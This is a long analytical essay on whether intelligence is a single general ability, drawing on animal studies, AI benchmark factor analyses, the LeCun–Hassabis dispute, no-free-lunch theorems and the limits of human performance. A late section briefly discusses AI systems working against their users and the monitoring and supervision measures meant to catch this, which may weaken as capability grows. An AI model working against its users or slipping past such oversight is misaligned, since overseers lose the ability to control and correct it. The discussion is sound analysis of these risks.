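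Results for apes are mixed. William Hopkins and colleagues found a general factor among 99 chimpanzees, with genes accounting for about half of the differences in it. Esther Herrmann and colleagues, using a similar set of tasks, found no general factor among 106 chimpanzees or among 105 children of about two and a half. The tasks may have been unsuitable for detecting one, or the correlations may have barely begun to form in such young children, as the mutual-help model predicts.

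Comparisons between species give higher figures. In 2006 Robert Deaner and colleagues combined experiments covering 24 groups of primates and nine kinds of problem, and found that a single ranking of general ability correctly predicted 85% of the groups' rankings. Another team counted reports of tool use, deception, social learning and similar behaviour in 62 primate species, and found that one factor accounted for 65% of the variation. In both studies, species with larger brains tended to rank higher. Burkart and colleagues conclude that general intelligence is probably not unique to humans.

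Their critics mostly accept the correlations but reject the conclusion. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, argue that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, not a trait of animals' minds. Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch add that a species with a bigger or better-insulated brain could be better at many separate skills without having any general skill. Federica Amici and colleagues tested 99 apes and monkeys from seven species on 17 tasks and found no general factor. They think several broad abilities would explain the differences between species better than one. *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (2020) warns that researchers can get spurious results by misapplying the techniques that reduce many scores to a few factors.

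Some animals have clearly specialised abilities. Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird, hides tens of thousands of pine seeds each autumn and finds many of them again months later, even under snow. Such a memory typically does not help birds with problems it did not evolve to solve. Spotted hyenas are as good at social problems as many monkeys, but there is no sign that they are equally good at other problems. Specialisation is easy to exaggerate, though. Some crows and jays plan ahead, but so can parrots that don't store food, so planning does not seem to be just part of a talent for storing food.

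To show that selection favours a general ability in the wild, researchers would have to find that animals with more of it leave more descendants. So far the results conflict. Among 21 male bowerbirds, those with a higher g had more mating success, but a study of 11 bowerbirds found no such link. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* suggests that selection can act on mental ability, but *General cognitive performance declines with female age* reports that in one wild bird species, better general performance went with raising fewer young. The last result fits the trade-offs that breeders found in guppies and flies. None of these studies shows that a single cause produces the scores, so they are at best indirect evidence that selection acted on such a cause.

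### A mind made of many adaptations

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argue that the mind is a collection of mechanisms that each evolved to solve a particular problem, such as recognising faces, choosing food or detecting cheats. A learner with no built-in guidance would face too many possibilities. For example, a rat that feels sick could blame anything it recently saw, heard or ate, and it might die before it found the cause. Rats readily learn to link nausea with a taste but not with a sound, presumably because bad food usually caused their ancestors' sickness.

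For humans, the best-known evidence is a card puzzle. Most people fail to check the right cards when the rule is "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". They do much better when the rule is "if someone is drinking beer, they must be over 18". Cosmides attributed this kind of difference to a mechanism for catching people who break social rules. Critics reply that the second rule is more familiar and that people interpret the two rules differently, so the puzzle does not prove such a mechanism exists.

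It is also hard to tell an evolved mechanism from a well-practised skill. Experienced readers recognise words instantly and can't help doing so, but writing is far too recent for people to have evolved a mechanism for reading. Burkart and colleagues call such learned habits secondary modules. They favour a mixture of evolved mechanisms and general learning, in which learning produces many of the skills that look specialised. This view seems the most plausible, since people can learn chess and algebra but learn a first language much more easily.

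If Cosmides and Tooby are even partly right, selection would have stopped improving each mental mechanism at a different point, because each had its own benefits and drawbacks. The argument from evolution then has to be made separately for each ability, and it is strongest for abilities that mattered little to our ancestors, such as mental arithmetic.

If g has a single common cause, evolution would have one stopping point for all abilities together. If abilities instead help one another, improving one is worth more because it also improves others. In the simulation by van der Maas and colleagues, raising one ability's limit by 1 unit adds 4 units of ability in total, so selection should have raised abilities further than if they had developed separately. Process overlap suggests that improving attention would have brought the greatest benefit, because weak attention limits performance on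 so many tasks.

### Intelligence borrowed from other people

The psychologist Michael Tomasello and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich attribute much of human success to learning from other people. Knowledge accumulates over generations until a society knows far more than any of its members could discover alone. Henrich illustrates this with the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. Aboriginal people, who had lived in the area for thousands of years, ate a plant called nardoo, which is poisonous unless carefully prepared. The explorers ate it too, apparently without learning the full method of preparation, and starved.

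Tomasello was also one of the researchers who gave Herrmann's tasks to young children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children and the chimpanzees did equally well on physical problems, such as tracking hidden objects and comparing quantities. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following a gesture, the children did much better. These results suggest that human children start with a special talent for learning from others, and that much of the later human lead in physical reasoning depends on it. The comparison may exaggerate the social difference, though, because the chimpanzees had to learn from humans rather than from other chimpanzees.

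Changes in test scores also show how much ability depends on surroundings. During the 20th century, average IQ scores rose by about three points per decade in many countries, too fast for genetic change to explain. The usual explanations are better schooling, nutrition and health. Natural selection therefore does not by itself determine a person's measured intelligence.

Culture could have raised or lowered the level of intelligence at which selection stopped. Copying a good tool is usually easier than inventing one, so once people lived among skilled neighbours, selection may have favoured better copying over better invention. In that case people may be much worse at solving new problems alone than biology would allow. But culture could also have made larger brains more useful, because there was more to learn. Burkart and colleagues favour this second idea. They argue that animals that learn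 from others can more reliably turn extra brain tissue into useful skills, so selection is more likely to favour large brains and general intelligence in those species. Both effects may have occurred, and nobody knows which was stronger.

### Do AI benchmark scores reduce to one factor?

A benchmark is a standard set of test problems for AI systems. Researchers can analyse models' benchmark scores the way psychologists analyse people's test scores. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes many public rankings as based on the naive assumption that each benchmark measures a separate ability. If that were true, a model's score in mathematics would not help predict its score in following instructions.

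Recent studies of language models have found that a single factor explains much more of the variation in test scores than is usual in humans. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variation. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79.4% for a set of leading models, which implies an average correlation of nearly 0.8 between benchmarks.

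Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a single number for capability to compare models that had taken different tests. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations. Their formula is

score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 of 2.65, so on an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 3, the formula predicts 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5.

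The formula fits well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average. The capability numbers also closely tracked a separate measure, the length of the tasks that models can complete. But Ho and colleagues assumed for simplicity that a single number can represent a model's capability, and they say that this can't be strictly true. The good fit shows that the assumption is useful, but it doesn't show that models have one underlying ability.

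Much of the AI factor may come from comparing old and new models. Newer models usually have more computing power, more data and better training methods, all of which help with most tasks. Two skills could be uncorrelated among models of the same generation, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. If differences between generations shifted both skills together, with a standard deviation of 2, the correlation across all models would be 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. Testing children aged five to fifteen together would inflate the general factor for the same reason.

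*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis that supports this explanation. The analysis found three related factors, for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, instead of one. The largest, comprehension, correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's parameter count. Size is therefore a plausible common cause of many benchmark scores, and engineers can increase it. But neither model size nor brain size is itself a mental ability.

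Companies' training choices could strengthen the general factor. The leading developers use similar designs and text, and they train each model to be good at mathematics, programming and science, partly because customers and rivals look at the same benchmarks. In effect, the companies select for high scores in every subject tested, which natural selection may never have done. If they had built one model for mathematics and another for law, the general factor would be weaker. Adding chess engines to the sample would also weaken it, since they play better than any human but can't answer a question about history.

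The choice of tests also matters. Many popular benchmarks consist of written questions with short answers that a computer can check, so they may measure much the same thing under different names. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* draws this conclusion from the strong factor it found. A set of tests that also included folding laundry, comforting a friend and running a shop for a year might show several factors. A better experiment would train models of the same size on different material and test whether improving one skill also improved the others. That could separate the effect of one ability on another from the effect of scale.

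Even with such a strong general factor, models have uneven abilities. Ho and colleagues found that on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted, but they did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves interpreting images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and at least one did worse than predicted on the programming benchmark. The researchers regard this as weak evidence that the companies were training for different things.

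The unevenness is greater when the comparison is with people. In VPCT, one of the benchmarks in the study, models have to predict which bucket a rolling ball will fall into, which almost any adult can see at a glance. In 2025 leading models still got many of these questions wrong, although they could answer graduate-level science questions better than most people with doctorates. Developers often close such gaps within months, but the tasks that are hard for models still differ from those that are hard for people. A single capability score can therefore rank models without showing which human abilities they have matched.

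## Can anything be smarter than humans if intelligence has many parts?

If the general factor is only a statistical summary and intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities, machines could still overtake people at one ability after another. But it would be unclear whether anything could be smarter than humans overall.

Critics draw three conclusions from the idea that intelligence has many parts. The first is that there is no scale on which anything could be above humans, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. The second is that human intelligence is specialised, which makes it a poor reference point for machines. The third is that no mind can be best at everything. A person can consistently accept any one of these and reject the other two.

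### Is there a scale?

In an essay published on The Technium, Kelly says people usually picture intelligence as something like loudness, a single quantity that rises from small animals to geniuses and could keep rising. He thinks a symphony is a better comparison because its instruments differ in pitch and tone as well as volume. If intelligence had one dimension, he argues, we should be able to rank animals as different as parrots, octopuses and blue whales, but there is no scientific evidence for such a ranking. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

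The computer scientist Ed Felten replied in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* that the conclusion does not follow. Playing centre field in baseball takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is far better at it than Felten, because they are all better than him at every one of those skills. One mind is said to dominate another if it is at least as good on every ability considered and better on at least one.

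The table gives invented scores for a human and three other minds.

| | Mathematics | Planning | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Mind A | 80 | 70 | 45 |
| Mind B | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Mind C | 95 | 60 | 30 |

Mind A dominates the human, so it is smarter whatever weight we give each ability. The units don't matter either, because dominance depends only on who is ahead on each ability. Mind B has the same three scores as the human in a different order, and it is ahead only if persuasion counts for more than mathematics. Mind C's rank also depends on the weights, but most choices favour it. If mathematics and planning count equally, the human is ahead only when persuasion makes up more than about 69% of the total weight.

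Dominance gives "smarter than humans" a clear meaning, but the standard gets harder to meet as the list of abilities grows. A machine with a 90% chance of beating humans at each of 20 unrelated abilities has only a 12% chance of beating them at all 20. The chance is higher if the abilities are correlated, as test scores are for both people and language models.

People also use the word "smarter" without meaning better at everything. Squirrels are better than humans at remembering where acorns are, but few people would hesitate to say that humans are smarter, because they give that skill very little weight. A machine could be smarter than humans in the same sense while remaining worse at several things people do well.

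Which abilities matter depends on the question. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good set the strictest standard when he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted by Chalmers in *The Singularity*). Good then argued that such a machine could design even better machines, because designing machines is one of those activities. That step only requires a machine to be better than humans at designing machines, even if it is much worse at other things, such as telling jokes.

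A reader who commented on Felten's post objected that the baseball example makes the comparison look too easy. We know fairly well which skills a centre fielder needs, and we can measure them objectively. Nobody has an equally good list for intelligence. A machine could therefore beat people on every test anyone had thought of and still lack some important ability.

The objection is a good reason to distrust claims of dominance based on a set of benchmarks. But we can often compare results without knowing which skills produced them. A baseball team can count how many runs a player prevents, and a company can see which of two managers makes more money over five years. If a machine lacked something important, it should eventually do worse at some task of this kind. However, such tests are slow and expensive, and it isn't clear how many would be enough.

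Felten expects machines to overtake people gradually, in more and more abilities. If so, people could reasonably disagree for a long time about whether machines are smarter, because they weight those abilities differently.

### LeCun, Hassabis and the world's best chess player

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is an illusion. Columbia Engineering reports that he made much the same argument in an earlier talk at Columbia University, explaining that our intelligence seems general to us because we don't notice the problems we can't imagine.

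LeCun's main example was chess. He said humans are terrible at it because good play requires exploring a huge tree of possible moves, and we don't have enough memory for that. Computers also mastered calculus decades ago, while robots still can't do what any cat can. LeCun concluded that our sense of which tasks are hard reflects our own abilities.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he called a system general if, in theory, its design could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The standard model of such a system is the Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. Hassabis described brains, and the large models behind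 current AI, as approximate Turing machines. He thought it amazing that people had invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. He added that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, may not play perfectly, but he has limited memory and limited time for each move. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

Both men can be right, because LeCun was discussing what people can do with the brains they have, while Hassabis was discussing what a brain could learn with unlimited time and memory. LeCun's question is more relevant to how much room there is above human intelligence. An old laptop could also compute anything computable with unlimited time and memory, so Hassabis's standard can't show how capable a real mind is.

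The dispute was not about whether machines could surpass people. LeCun has argued that people would stay in charge even if AI became far more capable, because intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. The two also partly agreed about current technology. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January, both said that the large language models of the time were not a path to human-level intelligence.

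LeCun and three co-authors set out the argument at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., February 2026). They consider two reasons for calling humans general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many different things, and the other is that people can train for almost any job, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They call both reasons circular, because people who give them define generality by what humans do and then find that humans have it.

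Their reply to Hassabis and Musk is that a brain with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This is true, but it is equally true of machines. For example, a rule that gives a yes-or-no answer for every combination of 100 yes-or-no inputs has a full table of about 10³⁰ answers. Almost all such rules have no description much shorter than that table, so all the computers in the world together could not store even one of them.

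Their discussion of chess is more useful. They say that Carlsen "is not objectively good at chess" but only good by human standards, since it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays much better. "Objectively" is too strong, because a comparison with computers is still a comparison, and nobody knows how far the best programs are from perfect play. But the example shows that human standards can be misleading. If Carlsen had lived before computers, nobody could have told from his games how much better chess could be played, because all his opponents would have been human.

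The claim that human intelligence is specialised supports the view that intelligence can go beyond the human level, although people often use it to dismiss talk of superhuman AI. If evolution fitted our minds to a limited set of tasks, even the best human performance on other tasks may be far below what is possible. This is close to the third step of the argument from evolution. Kelly asks what evidence there is that humans are not already at the limit of intelligence. There is such evidence for chess, at least, because programs play it better than any human.

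Goldfeder and colleagues accept this implication. They want researchers to replace the goal of general AI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed humans at any task they can do, as well as learn useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. A system that met this definition could eventually outperform humans at every human task if it kept its old skills while learning new ones.

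Chess may be an unusually favourable example. LeCun's explanation, that people lack the memory to search through enough moves, applies only to tasks where that kind of search helps. We can't infer from it how much better than a good human anyone could be at raising a child or negotiating a treaty.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem says

Some critics think mathematics rules out general intelligence. François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, made this argument in a 2017 essay that Mind Matters (2018) quotes. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which, in his summary, means that no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems. Goldfeder and colleagues also use the theorem.

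Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a version for search. Take a finite set X of options and a finite set Y of possible costs. A problem is any function f that assigns a cost to each option, so the number of possible problems is |Y| to the power of |X|. A search algorithm tries an option, learns its cost, and uses everything it has learned so far to choose an option it has not yet tried. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, any number of trials m, and any sequence d of m costs,

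Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where each sum runs over every possible problem f. In other words, if all problems are equally likely, every algorithm has the same chance of finding any given sequence of costs. All algorithms therefore have the same average performance on any measure that depends only on the costs they find. An algorithm that looks for the worst option does as well, on average, as one that looks for the best.

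A similar theorem covers learning from examples. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give a simple version in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. If there are k possible labels and every way of labelling the cases is equally likely, any algorithm's expected error on cases it hasn't seen is (k − 1)/k. With two labels, the expected error is one half, the same as random guessing.

An example similar to one in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) shows why. Suppose the sun has risen every day so far, and a learner has to predict whether it will rise on each of the next three days. There are eight possible sequences, all assumed to be equally likely. A learner who predicts three sunrises makes no mistakes in one sequence, one mistake in each of three, two in each of another three, and three in the last, for a total of 12 mistakes in 24 predictions. A learner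 who predicts that the sun will never rise again also makes 12 mistakes.

The result depends on treating all eight sequences as equally likely, which means past sunrises are no evidence about future ones. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years, which under this assumption is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. The assumption also implies that humans are no better than earthworms at solving problems. Anyone who cites the theorem against superhuman intelligence needs to explain why it doesn't also rule out humans being smarter than worms.

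The theorem also compares algorithms after the same number of trials, regardless of how long those trials take. Suppose that scores are spread evenly from 1 to 100 and that lower is better. Averaged over all possible problems, the best score found in one trial is about 50, and the best found in ten trials is about 10. So a mind that can try ten options in the time another takes to try one does better on average, even across all possible problems. The theorem also has exceptions. Wolpert and Macready later found that some algorithms are better than others, averaged over all possible problems, at producing a champion through self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself.

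Real problems are very different from a random sample of possible ones. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measure this difference with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given set of data. Almost all possible data sets are close to random noise. At most about two in 10³⁰ can be shortened by at least 100 bits, roughly the space needed to store a dozen letters. Real data sets can often be shortened by far more because they contain patterns.

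Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether unrelated subjects have enough in common for one kind of learner to work in all of them. They took neural networks designed for images and gave them tables of data on things like airline delays and clicks, rearranged to look like pictures. The tables had no spatial structure, but the networks still found patterns that applied to new cases. The researchers attribute this to a general preference for simple patterns, which they also found in untrained language models. The experiments show that doing well in one subject need not mean doing badly in another, though they don't show that one network would beat a specialist in each subject.

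Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, says the theorems do not imply that we should treat all problems as equally likely. But he warns that showing real problems are not equally likely is not enough to tell which algorithm to use for them. Even the standard practice of choosing the method that predicted best on fresh data relies on an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to state formally.

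The theorem implies that any mind that does better than chance does so because its assumptions suit the problems it faces. Human assumptions come from evolution and experience, and they suit a world of medium-sized objects and other people. Nothing in the theorem suggests that they are the best possible ones for quantum chemistry, or even for everyday life.

### What breadth costs

Limited resources force trade-offs. Kelly writes, "You cannot optimize every dimension," and compares a general-purpose mind to a Swiss Army knife, which does many jobs but none very well.

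Goldfeder and colleagues give more specific reasons. Training one network on several tasks can make it worse at each if the tasks require conflicting changes to the network, a problem known as negative transfer. Some large models reduce this problem by sending each query to a specialised part of the network, so even systems that seem general partly depend on specialisation. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, achieved its large gains in accuracy with a design and training specific to that task. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that tasks as different as predicting protein shapes and folding laundry should be given to separate AI systems.

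They also argue that a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This point is weaker, because no one needs a machine that can do infinitely many things. Useful tasks also overlap. Learning to read, for example, is part of learning law, medicine and cookery.

A general system may do only modestly worse on each task than a specialist, even when the tasks have nothing in common. Suppose that every tenfold increase in the resources devoted to a task adds 10 points to a system's score. A system that divides its resources equally among 100 unrelated tasks has a hundredth as much for each, so it scores 20 points less on each task than a specialist with the same total resources. If the specialists beat the best humans by 30 points, the general system still beats those humans by 10 points on all 100 tasks. These numbers are invented, and if the specialists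 were only 5 points ahead, the general system would lose to the best humans on every task.

Kelly's rule is about whether a generalist can beat specialists. But humans are generalists too, with one brain for all their tasks, so a machine could be worse than specialized systems at every task and still be smarter than humans.

### Many specialists working together

Kelly's more modest prediction about machines is that "no one entity will do all we do better". He points out that 200 years after the Industrial Revolution, machines as a class can outdo any person at running, lifting and precise cutting, but no single machine can beat an average person at everything.

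Someone who accepts this can still expect a collection of machines to outdo people. Suppose a human scores 60 on both law and chemistry, while one program scores 90 on law and 20 on chemistry, and another has the opposite scores. Neither program beats the human on both subjects. But if a third program sends every question to the right specialist, the whole system scores 90 on both. The system still beats the human if the third program chooses the right specialist more than about 57% of the time.

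Whether such a system counts as one entity is mostly a matter of definition. Kelly himself describes the human mind as a society of minds, and his list of possible superior minds includes one made of millions of dumb minds working together. If a brain with many specialised areas counts as one mind, a well-coordinated collection of programs could too. Users may not know or care how many programs produced an answer.

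The harder part is coordinating the specialists, because many problems don't divide neatly into fields such as law and chemistry. To plan a hospital, somebody has to consider medical needs, the building and the budget together, because a change to one affects the others. *Call Them Artificial Aliens* (Kelly, 2015) gives this as a reason to build more kinds of mind, since some problems may be so deep that solving them takes hundreds of kinds working together. But a large group of specialists can fail in ways that no member would alone. The forum post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* points out that institutions, and people with computers, come closer to general intelligence than individuals do but still have blind spots. It suggests that generalising may simply be very hard.

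That would limit a collection of machines, but it would also limit human organisations. Goldfeder and colleagues propose combining the strongest specialists into systems and having engineers deliberately design how they coordinate. Such a system could surpass people at many tasks without having a single set of goals, so we could not judge from its abilities alone whether it was dangerous. The danger would depend largely on who or what coordinated it.

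### Should we ask about power instead?

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop using the word "intelligence" in this debate. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that intelligence is not well defined as a comparison between species. They separate it into capability, roughly what a system can do, and power over its environment. A highly capable system with no money, equipment or access to other computers would have very little power.

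Narayanan and Kapoor describe the fear of superintelligence in two steps: greater capability gives AI systems more power, and greater power leads to a loss of human control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to think the first step is hard to prevent, so they try to ensure that powerful systems will have good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want to prevent capable systems from gaining too much power.

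Kelly's essay supports the idea that intelligence and power are different. He calls the belief that more intelligence is all it takes to solve our major problems "thinkism". He argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading the existing research and thinking hard about it, because the necessary experiments have not been done. The need for experiments limits how quickly a very intelligent machine could change the world, though such a machine might choose better experiments.

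Narayanan and Kapoor also compare people by their power, which includes what they can do with tools. Modern people have nearly the same biology as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. In that sense, Narayanan and Kapoor say, we are already superintelligent compared with people who lived before modern technology. This is another reason to think that an unaided human brain is not the limit of what is possible. But Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people using AI.

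In one respect, this claim cannot be false, because a person who copies every answer an AI gives will do exactly as well as the AI. That would be true however capable the AI became, so it can't reassure anyone about very capable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess, the human member of a team can hardly do better than defer to the machine. A child who copied a program's moves would play as well as Carlsen using the same program, so it seems useful to say that the program is better at chess than either of them.

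The claim is more informative when the person contributes something. A lawyer may know what a client really wants, and an engineer may remember why an earlier design failed. A person and an AI can then do better together than either alone, but only if the person can tell when the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI gives the right answer 95% of the time. If its user overrules it at random in one case out of ten, and is right in half of those cases, the team is right only 90.5% of the time.

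Speed causes another problem. Narayanan and Kapoor think that human slowness doesn't matter for most work, because few tasks need fast reactions, and that people can build automated tools for those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor. But speed also helps with work that doesn't need fast reactions. A system that can do a year of reading and calculation in a day can try many more approaches, and it loses most of this advantage if a person has to check every step. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that when a person must approve every decision, the approval usually becomes a rubber stamp, or a less safe competitor wins. People may therefore keep up with AI partly by checking less of what it does.

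Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is least helpful if an AI works against the people who use it, which is the case that matters most for catastrophic risk. Those people can't rely on its help, so we should compare the AI with people using other tools they trust. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend audits, monitoring, restricted access, and simpler, more reliable AI systems that supervise the more capable ones. The supervisors don't need to be as capable as the system they supervise, just as a bank's auditors don't need to be better traders than its staff. But these measures are likely to become less reliable as the difference in capability grows. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the difference to stay small for most real-world tasks, and we can test that prediction by measuring performance, without deciding what intelligence is.

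## Is human performance already close to the limit?

In an essay on The Technium, Kelly suggests that the limit of intelligence might be at or just above the human level. He argues that reason is probably finite, since temperature, space and speed all are, as far as science knows. He knows of no evidence for the common assumption that the limit is as far above us as we are above ants.

Intelligence probably has a limit, but that doesn't mean humans are near it. Speed has a limit too, and that limit, the speed of light, is about 24 million times the speed of the fastest sprinter. Nothing made evolution stop exactly at the highest possible level, so anyone who thinks humans are at the limit needs a further argument. Some argue that human minds can already understand anything any mind could. Others argue that luck limits performance at many tasks, and that trained people are already close to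 that limit.

### Can people already understand everything?

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers". With enough time and paper, a person can carry out any computation that a computer can by following the program's steps. If thinking is a kind of computation, a person could in principle work through any thought that any mind can have. Deutsch also believes that people can create new explanations on any subject. On this view, a better mind could differ from ours only in speed and memory, and we can add to both with computers.

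Deutsch's argument moves too quickly from carrying out a computation to understanding it. In an example by the philosopher John Searle, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding them. A person could likewise work through an alien physicist's reasoning on paper without learning any physics. Deutsch's conclusion therefore depends on his claim that people can create explanations on any subject. The history of science gives this claim some support, but it only includes explanations that people managed to think of.

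Kelly points out that the theory of universal computation assumes unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. The same problem arose with Hassabis's approximate Turing machines.

*How Smart Are Humans?* argues from a comparison with animals that AI may not end up incomprehensibly far above us. Humans have language, which lets them build up knowledge over generations, so the huge difference between human and animal achievements may not show that intelligence can vary enormously, as people often infer. The essay suggests that without language, we might be only about 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates. A species can acquire language only once, so the next improvement might be much smaller, and AI might produce "AI geniuses" but not "AI gods".

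It is hard to test how much of the difference comes from language, because the few well-documented children who grew up without it also suffered severe neglect or abuse. But even if language explains most of the difference, another advance like it may be possible. One reply to the essay points out that language passes on knowledge slowly and unreliably compared with copying a trained machine.

### How much would speed and memory buy?

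Even if Deutsch is right that better minds could differ from ours only in speed and memory, that difference could be very large. Andrew Wiles worked for about seven years on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A mind that thought in the same way but 10,000 times as fast would have needed about six hours.

Speed helps much less when the work doubles with each small increase in the size of a problem. Someone with time to check every combination of 20 yes-or-no choices could handle only 33 choices if they worked 10,000 times as fast. For problems like this, a better method matters more than a faster machine. Sorting a million names by comparing each one with every other takes about 500 billion comparisons, but a well-known method needs only about 20 million. Switching to it has the same effect as using a computer 25,000 times as fast.

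The main disagreement in the discussion of *How Smart Are Humans?* is whether such methods remain undiscovered for thinking in general. If the brain's methods are already close to the best possible, machines can surpass us only by using more hardware and data, which people could restrict. If much better methods exist, a machine might improve greatly on the hardware it already has. Nobody knows which is true. The essay's defender accepts that AI systems would have large advantages either way, because people can copy them and run them faster.

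Besides saving time, extra memory could help a mind find connections that people miss. People can hold only about four unrelated items in mind at once, and no scientist can read more than a tiny fraction of what others publish. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, while others reported poor blood flow in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which causes cold and painful fingers. Hardly any paper mentioned both. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later supported the idea. He didn't need any special kind of understanding to see the connection, but he did need to have read both sets of papers. A million papers can be paired in about 500 billion ways, so a mind that could remember all the papers might find many more such connections.

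### Tasks with a ceiling

Some tasks have a limit that people can reach. Noughts and crosses has only 5,478 possible positions, and if both players play perfectly, the game is a draw. No opponent, however intelligent, can beat a child who has learned the right replies.

Chess has a ceiling too, but it is far above the best human. Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated *d* points below an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) points per game, with a draw worth half a point. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2,882, in 2014, is the highest any human has reached. In 2025 the program Stockfish had a rating of about 3,650 on a leading list for computers. The two ratings are only roughly comparable, because people and programs mostly play in separate competitions. If they were directly comparable, Carlsen at his best would score about 1.2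 points in 100 games against Stockfish.

The best chess programs may be close to perfect play. When they start from the normal position, nearly all their games against each other end in draws, so tournament organisers give them unbalanced positions instead. Most experts believe that perfect play also leads to a draw.

Experts can also be wrong about where the limit is. For more than a century, chess players thought that a king and knight could usually hold a draw against a king and two bishops, because of a defensive position that two analysts had published in 1851. In 1983 the computer scientist Ken Thompson worked out every possible position with those pieces and found that the bishops nearly always win, although it can take 66 perfect moves.

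In chaotic systems such as the weather, measurement error limits how far ahead anyone can predict. Suppose that errors in measuring the atmosphere double every two days, and that a forecast becomes useless once they have grown a thousandfold. That takes about ten doublings, or 20 days. A cleverer forecaster with the same instruments could not predict further ahead than that, and instruments a thousand times as accurate would add only another 20 days. The real limit is probably shorter, because errors in small features such as single clouds grow much faster. Meteorologists usually put it at about two weeks for day-to-day weather.

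Even so, forecasts had a lot of room to improve before reaching that limit. A five-day forecast is now about as accurate as a one-day forecast was in 1980. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its GenCast system beat the leading conventional system on 97% of the measures it tested.

The error that remains however good the predictor is called irreducible error. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. If the best possible estimate from the available evidence is *p*, and somebody forecasts *q*, the average score is

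*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

Lower scores are better, and only the second term depends on skill. For an event with a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster averages 0.21 and one who says 60% averages 0.22. Almost all of the second forecaster's error is irreducible, so a large improvement in judgement can change the score very little. The irreducible part also depends on what evidence is available. For example, a coin hidden under somebody's hand has a 50% chance of being heads for anyone who hasn't looked at it.

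### Are people near the limit at forecasting?

Narayanan and Kapoor think trained people are already near the limit at predicting political events. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, especially if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They expected irreducible error to stop anyone from doing much better.

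The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people selected for an exceptional record of accurate probability forecasts. AI was clearly behind the superforecasters when the institute published *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, which put their lead at 0.017 Brier points, about a year of AI progress, and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026.

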